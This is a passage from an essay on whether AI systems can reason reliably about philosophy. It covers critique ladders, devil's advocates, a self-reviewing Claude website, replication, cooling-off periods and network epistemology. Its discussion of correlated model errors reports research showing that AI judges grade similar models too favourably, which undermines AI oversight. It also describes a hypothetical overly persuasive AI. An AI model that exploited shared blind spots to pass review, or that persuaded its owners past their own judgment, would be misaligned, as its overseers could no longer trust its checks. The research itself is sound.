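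The successful methods mostly relied on knowing the right answers in advance. Zhu and colleagues taught their models to report confidence accurately by rewarding confidence in answers already known to be right. Choi and colleagues got their largest improvement by letting any agent that reached the right answer keep it, which raised accuracy on formal logic from 50 percent to 68 percent after five rounds. They describe this as an upper bound, since in practice nobody has the answer. A system that does philosophy couldn't use either method for the same reason. It could use varied starting answers, because choosing them doesn't require knowing which is right. With Qwen, this raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right from 79 percent to 91 percent, but it doesn't identify which answer is right.

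### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, suggests an "escalating ladder" by which AI systems might come to judge philosophy better than people can. Human philosophers grade AI systems on their philosophical competence, and developers modify the systems to score higher. The best of those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The first round moves at human pace, but later rounds could run as fast as the hardware allows.

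The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. It is easier to tell that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at Parfit's level. If this holds at every step, each generation can pick out successors better than itself.

There is something to the premise that work is easier to check than to produce. Plenty of undergraduates can see that Parfit is good, but part of what they know is that able philosophers have spent forty years trying to answer him. A new AI philosopher would have no such record. Elasky and colleagues provide some evidence for the premise from programming and logic. Every model that solved problems in their tests was better at checking solutions than at producing them, succeeding on 60 to 74 percent of the problems and 76 to 91 percent of the checks. But this was equally true of the two pairs in which the critic didn't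 help, so the premise may be correct without being enough to make the ladder work. Small failures could also add up from one generation to the next, as they do in a long chain of reasoning.

The graders are supposed to assess competence, not whether they agree with the conclusions. This is sensible, because otherwise the first human graders would pass their opinions all the way up the ladder. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must have failed somewhere, such as that the Earth is flat. But in philosophy, people disagree about which conclusions those are. Many would see acceptance of the Repugnant Conclusion as a sign of faulty reasoning, while a convinced totalist would see it as a sign of consistency. A grader has to take a side before deciding whether the exception applies.

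Bentham's Bulldog raises the worry that skill might not lead to truth at all. The ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, and philosophers might become more competent without converging. One reply is that someone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, so enough competence in philosophy may reveal which moral theories are true. The comparison seems weak, because biologists also have physical evidence such as fossils. A better reply is that people already know things that no test could verify, such as that the universe didn't spring into existence five minutes ago with false signs of age. Whatever gives people such knowledge might work in AI systems too. That makes philosophical knowledge possible for a machine, but it doesn't show that selecting for skill would produce it. The post claims only that the world could probably build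 AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, with odds of perhaps 60 percent.

The same post describes another plan, which it credits to Carl Shulman and calls arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers are available, and then defer to the best performer on philosophy. The tests should expose systems that reason carelessly, but they might not distinguish between moral views, since a totalist and a critical-level theorist could make identical forecasts for a century. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that moral questions may come down to having the right intuitions to begin with.

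One reader predicts in a comment under the post that a superintelligent AI will say moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is false, and that philosophers like the author will refuse to accept it. If that happened, the philosophers might be stubborn or right. A high position on the ladder wouldn't show which, and a faster ladder would only lead to the disagreement sooner.

### Critics who don't believe the objection

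Human opponents usually believe what they say, but a designer who wants opposition inside an AI system can tell a model to object, as a committee might appoint a devil's advocate. Psychologists have compared appointed critics with sincere ones in human groups.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on devil's advocates. A participant discusses how much compensation to award in a case. Two others agree with her that it should be low, and a third argues that it should be high. In one version this is presented as his real opinion, and in the other the experimenter has asked him to play devil's advocate. The experimenters scripted all the arguments, which are identical in both versions. In such a study, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for what they already believed.

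*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) examined the solutions participants came up with rather than the thoughts they listed. It also varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's own position, and whether that position matched the assigned one. A sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than a role-player did. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth explained that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending."

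Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from the listeners. People seem to think harder about an objection when they believe somebody means it. An AI listener may not react this way, and a designer could always avoid telling it that the critic was following instructions. So sincerity may not matter much in this way inside software, though it would matter to human philosophers who read the software's objections.

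A sincere critic's objection also tells the reader something about the argument, because the critic would have agreed with a good one, whereas a critic under orders would have objected to anything. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree with the solver, which may partly explain why its opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a side, and human judges still improved, so an assigned objection can help someone who can assess it. A designer can reproduce the informative kind of disagreement by letting critics choose whether to object, without first deciding whether language models believe anything.

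Persistence is harder to copy. A philosopher convinced that totalism is false may return to it for thirty years and notice a case that makes trouble for it while reading about something else. A model instructed to keep attacking totalism can do the equivalent of thirty years' work very quickly, but it will also go on attacking after somebody has answered the objection, because its instructions don't allow it to accept an answer. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist about investors who take a middle way. After deciding to buy a stock, they spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then have to answer questions about it. She called this "a clone of authentic dissent." An AI critic could do the same in minutes, unless the days are also needed for the first enthusiasm to fade.

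### A philosophy website that reviews itself

At least one system already runs continuous adversarial critique on philosophy. *The Unfinishable Map* (Southgate, 2026) describes a website of the same name where Anthropic's Claude models write, criticize and rewrite articles about consciousness and related subjects. Southgate built the system, and the only source for what follows is this preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed.

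The system follows five fixed commitments, beginning with dualism, the view that consciousness isn't reducible to physical processes. Some sessions write new articles. In others, a "pessimistic" reviewer looks for gaps and missing counterarguments, an "optimistic" one looks for strengths that too much cutting might destroy, and a "deep" reviewer rewrites the text. In about two months the system produced 505 articles and 1,334 reviews for roughly $540. The reviews found real mistakes, including six citations of works that don't exist as cited and ten claims credited to the wrong person. One article dismissed a rival theory of consciousness by comparing the mind to a thermometer, and a reviewer pointed out that this was a straw man. Another discussed "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, and didn't account for the site's own commitments, which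 rule out complete physical identity.

Among articles with at least three deep reviews, the average number of critical errors found fell from 1.60 in the first review to 0.54 in the second and 0.29 in the third. This could mean that few errors were left, or that the reviewers had found most of the errors they could see. Southgate occasionally asked GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from a different company, for an outside review. In one article, it found five significant errors that Claude's reviews had missed, including a false statement about what the philosopher under discussion had claimed. There were only five outside reviews because Southgate had to request each one by hand.

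Southgate worries most about "counterargument absorption", the preprint's term for a process in which one reviewer finds a strong objection and another rewrites the article to deflect it, possibly without answering it honestly. After many rounds, the article is harder to attack but no more likely to be true. More computation would make this worse by producing more objections to absorb. Reviewers check whether articles agree with their sources, each other and the five commitments, but none of these checks can count against the commitments themselves. The system can rewrite an article on dualism in response to every objection its critics find, but only Southgate could make it give up dualism, and Southgate spends about four hours a week on the project.

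## Replication and agreement across many runs

Philosophers can repeat each other's work by rerunning a survey of people's intuitions, working through an argument again without looking at the original, or starting from different premises to see whether they reach the same view. AI systems could rework an argument thousands of times in an afternoon. How strongly agreement among those runs supports a conclusion depends on whether their errors are independent, even when nearly every run agrees and the conclusion looks very well confirmed.

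### Repeating an experiment on intuitions

Experimental philosophers ask ordinary people to judge the cases that other philosophers argue about. In a well-known 2004 study, Edouard Machery and colleagues gave students in the United States and Hong Kong a story in which Kurt Gödel stole his theorem from a man called Schmidt. They asked whether someone who has heard only that "Gödel" proved the theorem is talking about the thief or Schmidt when using the name. The American students were more likely than the Hong Kong students to say the thief, which many philosophers of language had taken to be the obvious answer.

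In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) tested how often such findings hold up. Twenty research teams in eight countries repeated a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70 percent replicated. On a more lenient test, which required that the new effect not fall below the original's margin of error, 28 of 34 studies passed. The Gödel study did not replicate, although other researchers have replicated it several times, once with children.

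The project replaced at least one study that would have taken too many resources, so the sample may lean slightly towards studies that are easy to run. Cova and colleagues suggest that experimental philosophy may replicate well because its researchers form a small community and can hold each other accountable. They also mention a more cynical explanation, that experimental philosophers don't know enough statistics to massage their data.

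According to *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, studies that changed the content of a story replicated very well, but studies of differences between groups of people, or of the setting in which people answered, often didn't. One objection is that the project included very few studies of demographic differences, so their failures don't support a general conclusion.

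A successful replication shows that people do judge a case in a certain way, which philosophers should know before they use the judgment as evidence. It doesn't show that the judgment is correct. If a thousand new participants find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, a totalist can still say they are all mistaken.

Faster reasoning hardly speeds up this kind of replication, because the participants still read and answer at human speed. Language models could answer in their place, but that would only show how the models respond to the stories.

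### Redoing an argument

Software is much better suited to rebuilding arguments. Suppose a paper claims that, on critical-level views, adding people whose lives are worth living can make the world worse. A reader who hasn't seen the paper's reasoning can test the claim on her own example, and if she gets the same result, that step probably contains no error. A thousand fresh copies of a model can do the same, so this check is compute-bound. It should catch a dropped minus sign, or a word that changes its meaning halfway through. But it doesn't test the premises, because everyone who rebuilds the argument starts from them, and disagreements in philosophy are usually about premises.

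A philosopher can test the premises by checking whether different ones lead to the same conclusion. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism, which moral philosophers usually treat as rivals, support the same principles. If that's true, each tradition gains some support from the others. But Parfit also decided which version of each was best, and a philosopher who hopes for agreement may favor versions that agree.

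### What a thousand runs are worth

A designer can cheaply collect a thousand answers about totalism from one model within hours. The answers would differ somewhat because the model's word choice is partly random. But all thousand runs would share the same training and any mistakes the model learned from it.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys gives a way to discount for shared errors. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, such as the threshold in a critical-level view. Each judge's error has variance v (the average of the squared error, if the errors average zero), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The variance of the panel's average estimate includes a term for each judge and a term for each pair of judges:

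[n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would be as reliable as the panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 1,000 and r = 0.2, m is 1,000 / 200.8, or about 5. Ten runs are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, and a million runs to only about 5, because m can't exceed 1/r.

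Even 5 may be too many. The correlation measures whether errors vary together from one question to the next, so it doesn't reflect a mistake that is the same on every question. If every run sets every threshold 0.1 too high, r doesn't change, and averaging the runs doesn't remove the mistake.

Calculating r also requires knowing the right answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the formula for a model that repeatedly judges whether a response is correct. A perfect model would accept every correct response and reject every incorrect one, so its judgments would always agree even though it had no errors to share. The paper therefore measures correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. Before this separation, two models that reason by default seemed to have much higher correlations than the others, but the difference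 disappeared afterward. Philosophers can't separate responses this way without an answer key.

### How far language models share errors

Researchers have measured the correlation between models on quizzes and classification tasks, which have known answers. In one part of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. In another part, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

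We should expect some of this overlap, since people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers, and two human students might choose the same one. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

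*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of agreement between models that subtracts the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of the questions, and they would give the same wrong answer by chance on another 0.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, they have 8.7 points of extra agreement out of a possible 18.7, which gives a score of 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

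Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. These models are well behind today's best, but the three much newer judges mentioned earlier, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, also shared far more errors than independent judges would have.

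Similarity also affects how models judge each other. When Goel and colleagues had the largest Qwen2.5 model grade written answers, it accepted 71 percent of those from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent). Across nine judges, answers from models more similar to the judge tended to get higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI judge of philosophical arguments might likewise accept an error because it makes the same one.

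The task in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to philosophy. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so a model with better judgment than the majority would have been marked wrong. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1 percent of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

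Kohli also asked the models to reason step by step, but this didn't help, as the correlation rose to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies helped very little, because pairs from different families had nearly the same average correlation as pairs from the same family. Simulated panels of ten people did about twice as well, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets. Kohli drew their votes at random from the pooled human answers, so the figures don't account for any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

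Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 judges and still got only about two independent votes. They also show that the number of people a panel is equivalent to depends on what the panel is for. The 32 judges reproduce the full spread of human opinion on each item as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, but they are equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people if the aim is only to have judges who depart from human opinion in different directions. A panel can therefore be quite varied and still represent human opinion poorly.

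Panels can still be useful despite these low numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for products sold online, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still did better together than any one of them. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge usually did as well as the whole panel or better. Designers can also choose members more carefully. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest judges in small panels with judges that ranked much lower, which made the panels 25 to 56 percent more varied on their measure and slightly more accurate. The strongest judges had been duplicating each other, but the researchers needed human answers for comparison to find that out.

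### A river, a weaver and a pickpocket

In those tasks models choose among given answers, but philosophers also have to come up with theories and objections themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how varied language models' responses are to open-ended requests. The researchers collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests. They used another program to turn the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scored how similar the responses were. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

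Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses to the same request will look similar even if they contain different ideas. In their tests, between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs collected by Jiang and colleagues scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness seems real. Neither group measured how similar people's responses would be, so it is hard to say how much.

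When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent of the responses included a river, but the responses contained 37 different comparisons in all. 16 percent compared time to a pickpocket, and responses occasionally compared it to a glacier or a calligrapher. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses.

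Repeated runs may therefore be more useful for finding ideas than for confirming them. If an unusual objection to totalism appears on average in one run out of 200, a thousand runs have a 99 percent chance of producing it at least once. But somebody has to spot it among hundreds of copies of the usual objection, and a vote across runs would discard it.

### Simulating many civilizations

Current models share errors, probably in part because they all learned from much the same human writing. Wei Dai suggested a much more ambitious source of independent opinions in an online exchange with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Dai imagines someone with vast computing power and an obedient AI who isn't very good at philosophy. The AI may be no better at philosophy, or it may be so persuasive that it could talk its owner into anything. Dai proposes that this person simulate a range of civilizations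 diverse enough that they don't all fall into the same traps, and look at how their philosophical conclusions are distributed.

Another participant in the exchange doubted that a civilization capable enough to do this, and wise enough to see that it should, would still be bad at philosophy. Dai replied that even very competent civilizations might want the extra check, because thousands or millions of simulations would use a tiny fraction of the resources that a philosophical mistake could waste across a whole universe.

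Kokotajlo illustrated the problem with a hypothetical AI that announces that only the minimization of suffering matters. When questioned, it explains that by "suffering" it means something like training loss, the error score that developers reduce when they train a model. It cites simplicity and intuition as its reasons. Its owner doesn't share the intuition but is afraid to keep asking in case the AI is too persuasive. Kokotajlo said the usual proposal is to have the AI predict what its owner would conclude with more intelligence and time, and explain where the prediction depends on the starting conditions.

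Kokotajlo also questioned whether the simulations would add anything. If the owner trusts the AI to search thousands of civilizations for good examples of reasoning, why not trust it to reason that way itself? The owner could ask it for ten thousand years of philosophy in styles of argument the owner would accept.

Dai answered that the AI wouldn't have to pick out good reasoning. The simulators would put all the philosophical results, unfiltered, in a secure database that nobody would read at first, since some of the arguments might be dangerous to read. They would then run simple programs on it to gather statistics, such as what share of civilizations believe they have solved ethics or decision theory, how many clusters the solutions fall into, and whether certain kinds of minds or societies tend to reach certain conclusions. After that, they would decide which clusters seemed safe and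 promising enough to examine. Dai also worried about being too biased to be a good starting point for an AI that predicts its owner's considered views.

This answer seems to meet part of Kokotajlo's objection, because the simulators could learn something from the statistics that one reasoner wouldn't discover by thinking for longer. Suppose some simulated species lay thousands of eggs and lose most of their young, while others raise one child at a time. If almost all the egg-layers reject totalism and almost all the others accept it, the simulators should suspect that biology explains at least one group's view. If both groups accept it equally often, that explanation looks much weaker.

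But simple programs might not be able to produce the more useful statistics. A simple program could count the civilizations that claim to have solved ethics, but to tell whether two alien theories are both versions of totalism, it would have to understand them. Kokotajlo could then ask again why the program shouldn't do the philosophy itself. Dai could reply that it is easier to recognize two theories as the same than to judge whether either is true. That seems right, though the simulators would still be relying on software whose philosophical judgment they doubt.

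Someone also has to choose the civilizations. If one AI designs them all, they may reflect its assumptions about what minds can be like. At r = 0.2, a million civilizations provide no more evidence than five independent ones. Letting different species evolve inside the simulations might greatly reduce r, but the simulators couldn't measure the reduction without knowing the right answers. They would also have to decide beforehand whether simulated people can suffer, because if so, running a million histories with their wars and famines could be a terrible moral mistake.

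### Does agreement point to the truth?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks convergence could be informative even without simulated civilizations. Several different AI systems could each train their own line of philosophers, and people could trust the results on subjects where the lines converge, because systems that were getting at the truth would be expected to converge. That may well be so, but systems might also converge for other reasons. Agreement supports a view only if agreement is more likely when the view is true than when it is false.

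Suppose that several models judge a view that has an even chance of being true, and that each model is right 70 percent of the time. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, there is a 20 percent chance that they all repeat an answer from their shared training data, and this answer is right 60 percent of the time. The table gives the chance in each case that the view is true if every model accepts it.

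| Number of models, all in agreement | Independent errors | Possible shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 64% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

If models may share a source, unanimous agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among three. A hundred independent models that are each right 70 percent of the time would almost never all agree. So if a hundred such models do agree, they have almost certainly repeated an answer from a shared source, and their agreement is only as reliable as that source. The 70 percent figure is invented, but the result holds for any fixed chance of a shared source, however small, once there are enough models.

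Carl Shulman's plan to train systems that reason in different ways could reduce this problem, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the best ones so that their individual quirks cancel out. But the systems might still share moral assumptions, where differences matter most. One worry about AI philosophers is that a system that can't feel pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems will probably pick up many human intuitions from their training data. This is reassuring if the intuitions are right, but even systems that reason quite differently could share any that are wrong.

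Convergence would be more impressive if several systems all came to accept totalism even though most of their training texts reject it. They couldn't merely be repeating the majority view. They might still share a habit of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to simplicity, as the AI in Kokotajlo's example seems to do. A developer could test for this by training some systems to give simplicity less weight and checking whether they still accept totalism.

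Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement, and nobody needs to know the right answer to detect it. If a model accepts totalism in 900 of 1,000 runs with an argument's premises in one order, but in only 400 of 1,000 with them in another, the order is affecting its conclusion, even though it gives no good reason for or against totalism. A fast philosophical community could test every conclusion this way before building on it. Human philosophers can't test their own papers this way, because nobody can read a paper a thousand times as if it were new.

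## Cooling-off periods and slow communication

Putting a paper away for a while is the closest a human author can come to reading it as if it were new. Communities also build delays into their decisions. Referees may take months over a journal article, and many parliaments debate a bill several times before they pass it. Such a pause can let anger and enthusiasm fade, help people see the problem afresh, and give new information time to arrive and outsiders time to object. Ideas also used to spread slowly, whether or not anybody wanted them to, and some philosophers of science think this can save a community from settling on a mistake.

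AI systems that deliberate at machine speed will have neither kind of delay unless designers add it. At k = 1,000, a system that stops for 30 days gives up about 82 years of deliberation. Designers will therefore be tempted to skip the wait, so it is important to know what benefits they would lose.

### Ten minutes and a questionnaire

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people usually reject very low ones. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, tested whether responders would still reject them after a short wait.

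Grimm and Mengel's 2010 working paper describes the experiment in more detail. The participants were 168 students at Maastricht University, and each pair divided 10 euros. Half the responders answered the offer before filling in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes, and half answered after it. Nobody who answered at once accepted an offer of 1 euro, but 66 percent of those who waited did. For offers of 2 euros, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 percent. Some questionnaires asked about favorite colors, others resembled an intelligence test, and others asked about social justice, but the content made no detectable difference. The samples were small, since each group had 42 responders and only some received a low offer.

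Grimm and Mengel cite brain studies that link rejections to regions associated with anger and disgust, but they didn't measure anger themselves. Longer waits don't always reduce rejections. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* reports an internet experiment in which responders had 24 hours to cool off. Those playing for tickets in a lottery with large prizes rejected fewer unfair offers after the wait, but those playing for cash went on rejecting them.

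The ten-minute delay may not have corrected anything. A responder who turns down 1 euro loses money but also refuses to accept an unfair division, and some people would do that even after a year of calm thought. Grimm and Mengel ask which of the two decisions reveals what people really prefer. A delay that cools every reaction equally is no more likely to remove false views than true ones.

Whether cooling off helps probably depends on where the feeling came from. An author furious at a critic's rudeness will judge the criticism better after calming down, because the rudeness has no bearing on whether the criticism is right. But many philosophers treat their repugnance at Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion as evidence against totalism. If that feeling wore off after a month, a totalist would say these philosophers had overcome a prejudice, while a critic of totalism would say they had got used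 to something terrible.

Waiting ten minutes does not help a language model cool off. If an AI author becomes defensive in a hostile exchange, the cause lies in its weights (the numbers that training produced) or its context window (the text it reads when it produces an answer), and waiting changes neither. A designer can instead delete the exchange and pass the criticism to a copy that hasn't read the insults. The people who decide whether to act on the system's conclusions still cool down at human speed, so they still need the delay.

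### Setting a problem aside

Psychologists call a break from an unsolved problem "incubation". Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that breaks help. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reports that their analysis covered 117 studies and found an average improvement of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who takes a break does better than about 61 percent of people who work straight through. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found an average improvement of 0.39 standard deviations across 52 studies, and the effect was strongest when people had received misleading cues.

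One of the two main explanations for why breaks help people solve problems is that they forget a bad approach they were stuck on. The psychologist Segal let people work on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck, then gave them a break of either 4 or 12 minutes. The break helped, but its length made no difference, which suggests they only needed to turn their attention away from the puzzle. In another experiment that Gilhooly describes, people given a misleading hint were more likely to solve the problem if they had forgotten the hint, and more of them forgot it after a longer break.

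The other explanation is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. Gilhooly favors this view because breaks help even when they begin right after the instructions, before anyone has had time to get stuck. In Gilhooly's laboratory, people asked to think of unusual uses for everyday objects benefited more from an immediate break than from a later one. Smith, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, disagrees in a review chapter and considers the word "incubation" misleading because it suggests unconscious work.

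A designer of AI philosophers doesn't need to know whether breaks work by forgetting or by unconscious thought, because it is hard to see why either should need calendar time. A copy with an empty context window retains nothing from the earlier work, and unconscious thought is a kind of computation, which software can do more of without waiting.

Starting a model with an empty context window may discard too much. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks from a problem helped more after longer preparation, so people seem to keep something useful from their earlier work while they lose their fixation on a bad approach. A new copy of a model starts with neither the useful work nor the fixation. The designer can give it notes from the earlier work, but the notes may bring the fixation back. Suppose the first copy has spent a long time defending totalism and writes, "The remaining difficulty is to explain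 why the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant." A second copy reading this will probably look for an explanation, and may not ask whether the conclusion seems repugnant because it is false.

### Philosophers and trolleys

A pause might also help people notice when something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, has influenced their judgment. Philosophers should be unusually good at this, since they spend much of their working lives comparing imaginary cases that differ slightly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with degrees at that level in other subjects.

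Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In the "Switch" case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the "Push" case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar. (Some participants saw a third case, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.) Participants rated each act from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) among people who saw it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) among people who saw it second. When Switch came first, 24 percent rated Switch and Push the same, compared with 45 percent when Push came first.

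Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Half the participants instead read how many people would die under each response. A similar pair of cases involved a nuclear meltdown. Among philosophers seeing their first such case, 32 percent chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people saved, and 79 percent when the options gave the number who would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 percent.

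Half the participants were told to reflect, to consider arguments on both sides, and to imagine other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other half, and they were less likely to rate the two trolley cases equally (39 percent, compared with 54). But the order of the cases and the wording of the options influenced both halves equally. Philosophers did no better than other academics, even philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had long had a stable opinion about them.

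One objection is that the wording may have been relevant. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case people saw, but answers to that case were closer to an even split. They grant that people might have had some other good reason for their answers.

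The experiment is little guide to the effect of long delays, because its delay lasted only a minute and a half. But it gives reason to doubt that reflection alone removes this kind of influence. Even right after the experimenters asked them to think about other descriptions of the case, participants who knew framing effects well still answered differently when the description changed.

### A copy that has never seen the draft

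Software can avoid order effects in a way the philosophers couldn't. A designer can give Push to one copy of a model and Switch to another, so that neither verdict depends on the other. But if the two acts really are equally bad, a person who sees both cases can notice this and correct one of her verdicts, while the separate copies can't. It may be best to collect separate verdicts first and then show both to a third copy, which would at least show how much the comparison changes the verdicts.

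A fresh context doesn't protect against framing effects, because even a new copy has to read the case in some wording. The 32 and 79 percent figures came from philosophers who had seen only one case of that kind, so they too came to it fresh. Those who had already seen a similar case with the opposite wording were less affected by the wording, so remembering earlier cases may protect against framing effects better than starting fresh.

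A fresh context also doesn't remove an error that the model would make again from the beginning. A model may miss a mistake in its own reasoning partly because the faulty reasoning is in front of it, and a new copy without that text might do better. But the Claude models on Southgate's website review articles in separate sessions, and they still missed errors that another company's model found. A human author who returns to a draft after a month has the same problem with her lifelong beliefs, although the month may have changed some of them.

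### What arrives during the wait

Emptying a context window can't bring in new information or give outsiders time to object, because both depend on time passing in the outside world. A university that publishes a draft policy on animal research and waits 30 days may hear from a technician who knows something nobody on the committee knew.

Letting the system continue during the 30 days would keep it from sitting idle, but at k = 1,000 the technician's objection would then reach a community that had spent up to 82 years building on the draft. Human communities have trouble giving up a view that their members have defended for a decade. Software needn't be stubborn in that way, but somebody would still have to trace which later conclusions depended on the mistake. This would be easier if the system recorded what each conclusion was based on.

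### How news spreads among researchers

A slow exchange of ideas may help even when nobody pauses to reconsider. This possibility comes from network epistemology, the study of how the structure of a social network influences the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon (Zollman 2025). *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007), an early and influential paper in the field, uses a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

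In a thought experiment, four medical researchers can use an old treatment or a new one. They know how well the old one works but not whether the new one is better. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her belief with Bayes's rule. Using the old treatment provides no information about the new one, so if the new one is better but everyone returns to the old one, they will never discover their mistake.

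In Zollman's example, the researchers begin with different degrees of belief that the new treatment is better. C and D think it probably is, so they try it. The treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result. Such a result has a 40 percent chance if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of about 1.94. The two results reduce D's odds to 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

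| Researcher | Starting belief | After hearing both results | After hearing only her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone hears every result, all four are now below 0.5 and give up the new treatment forever, even though it is better. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D hears only her own result, she stays above 0.5 and tries the new treatment again. One good result would take her back to 0.66.

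Zollman simulated communities of different sizes and shapes. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbors. A "wheel" adds a central member connected to everyone, and in a "complete" network everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs at each size, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found much the same trade-off between accuracy and speed.

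In a sparse network, a run of bad luck reaches only a few researchers directly. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed treatments in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher still used the new treatment, the complete network was nearly three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

Slow communication protects a community only against dropping a good new idea too early. The community doesn't need it to reject a bad one. When the old treatment is better, every network eventually settles on it, because anyone who tries the new one keeps seeing poor results.

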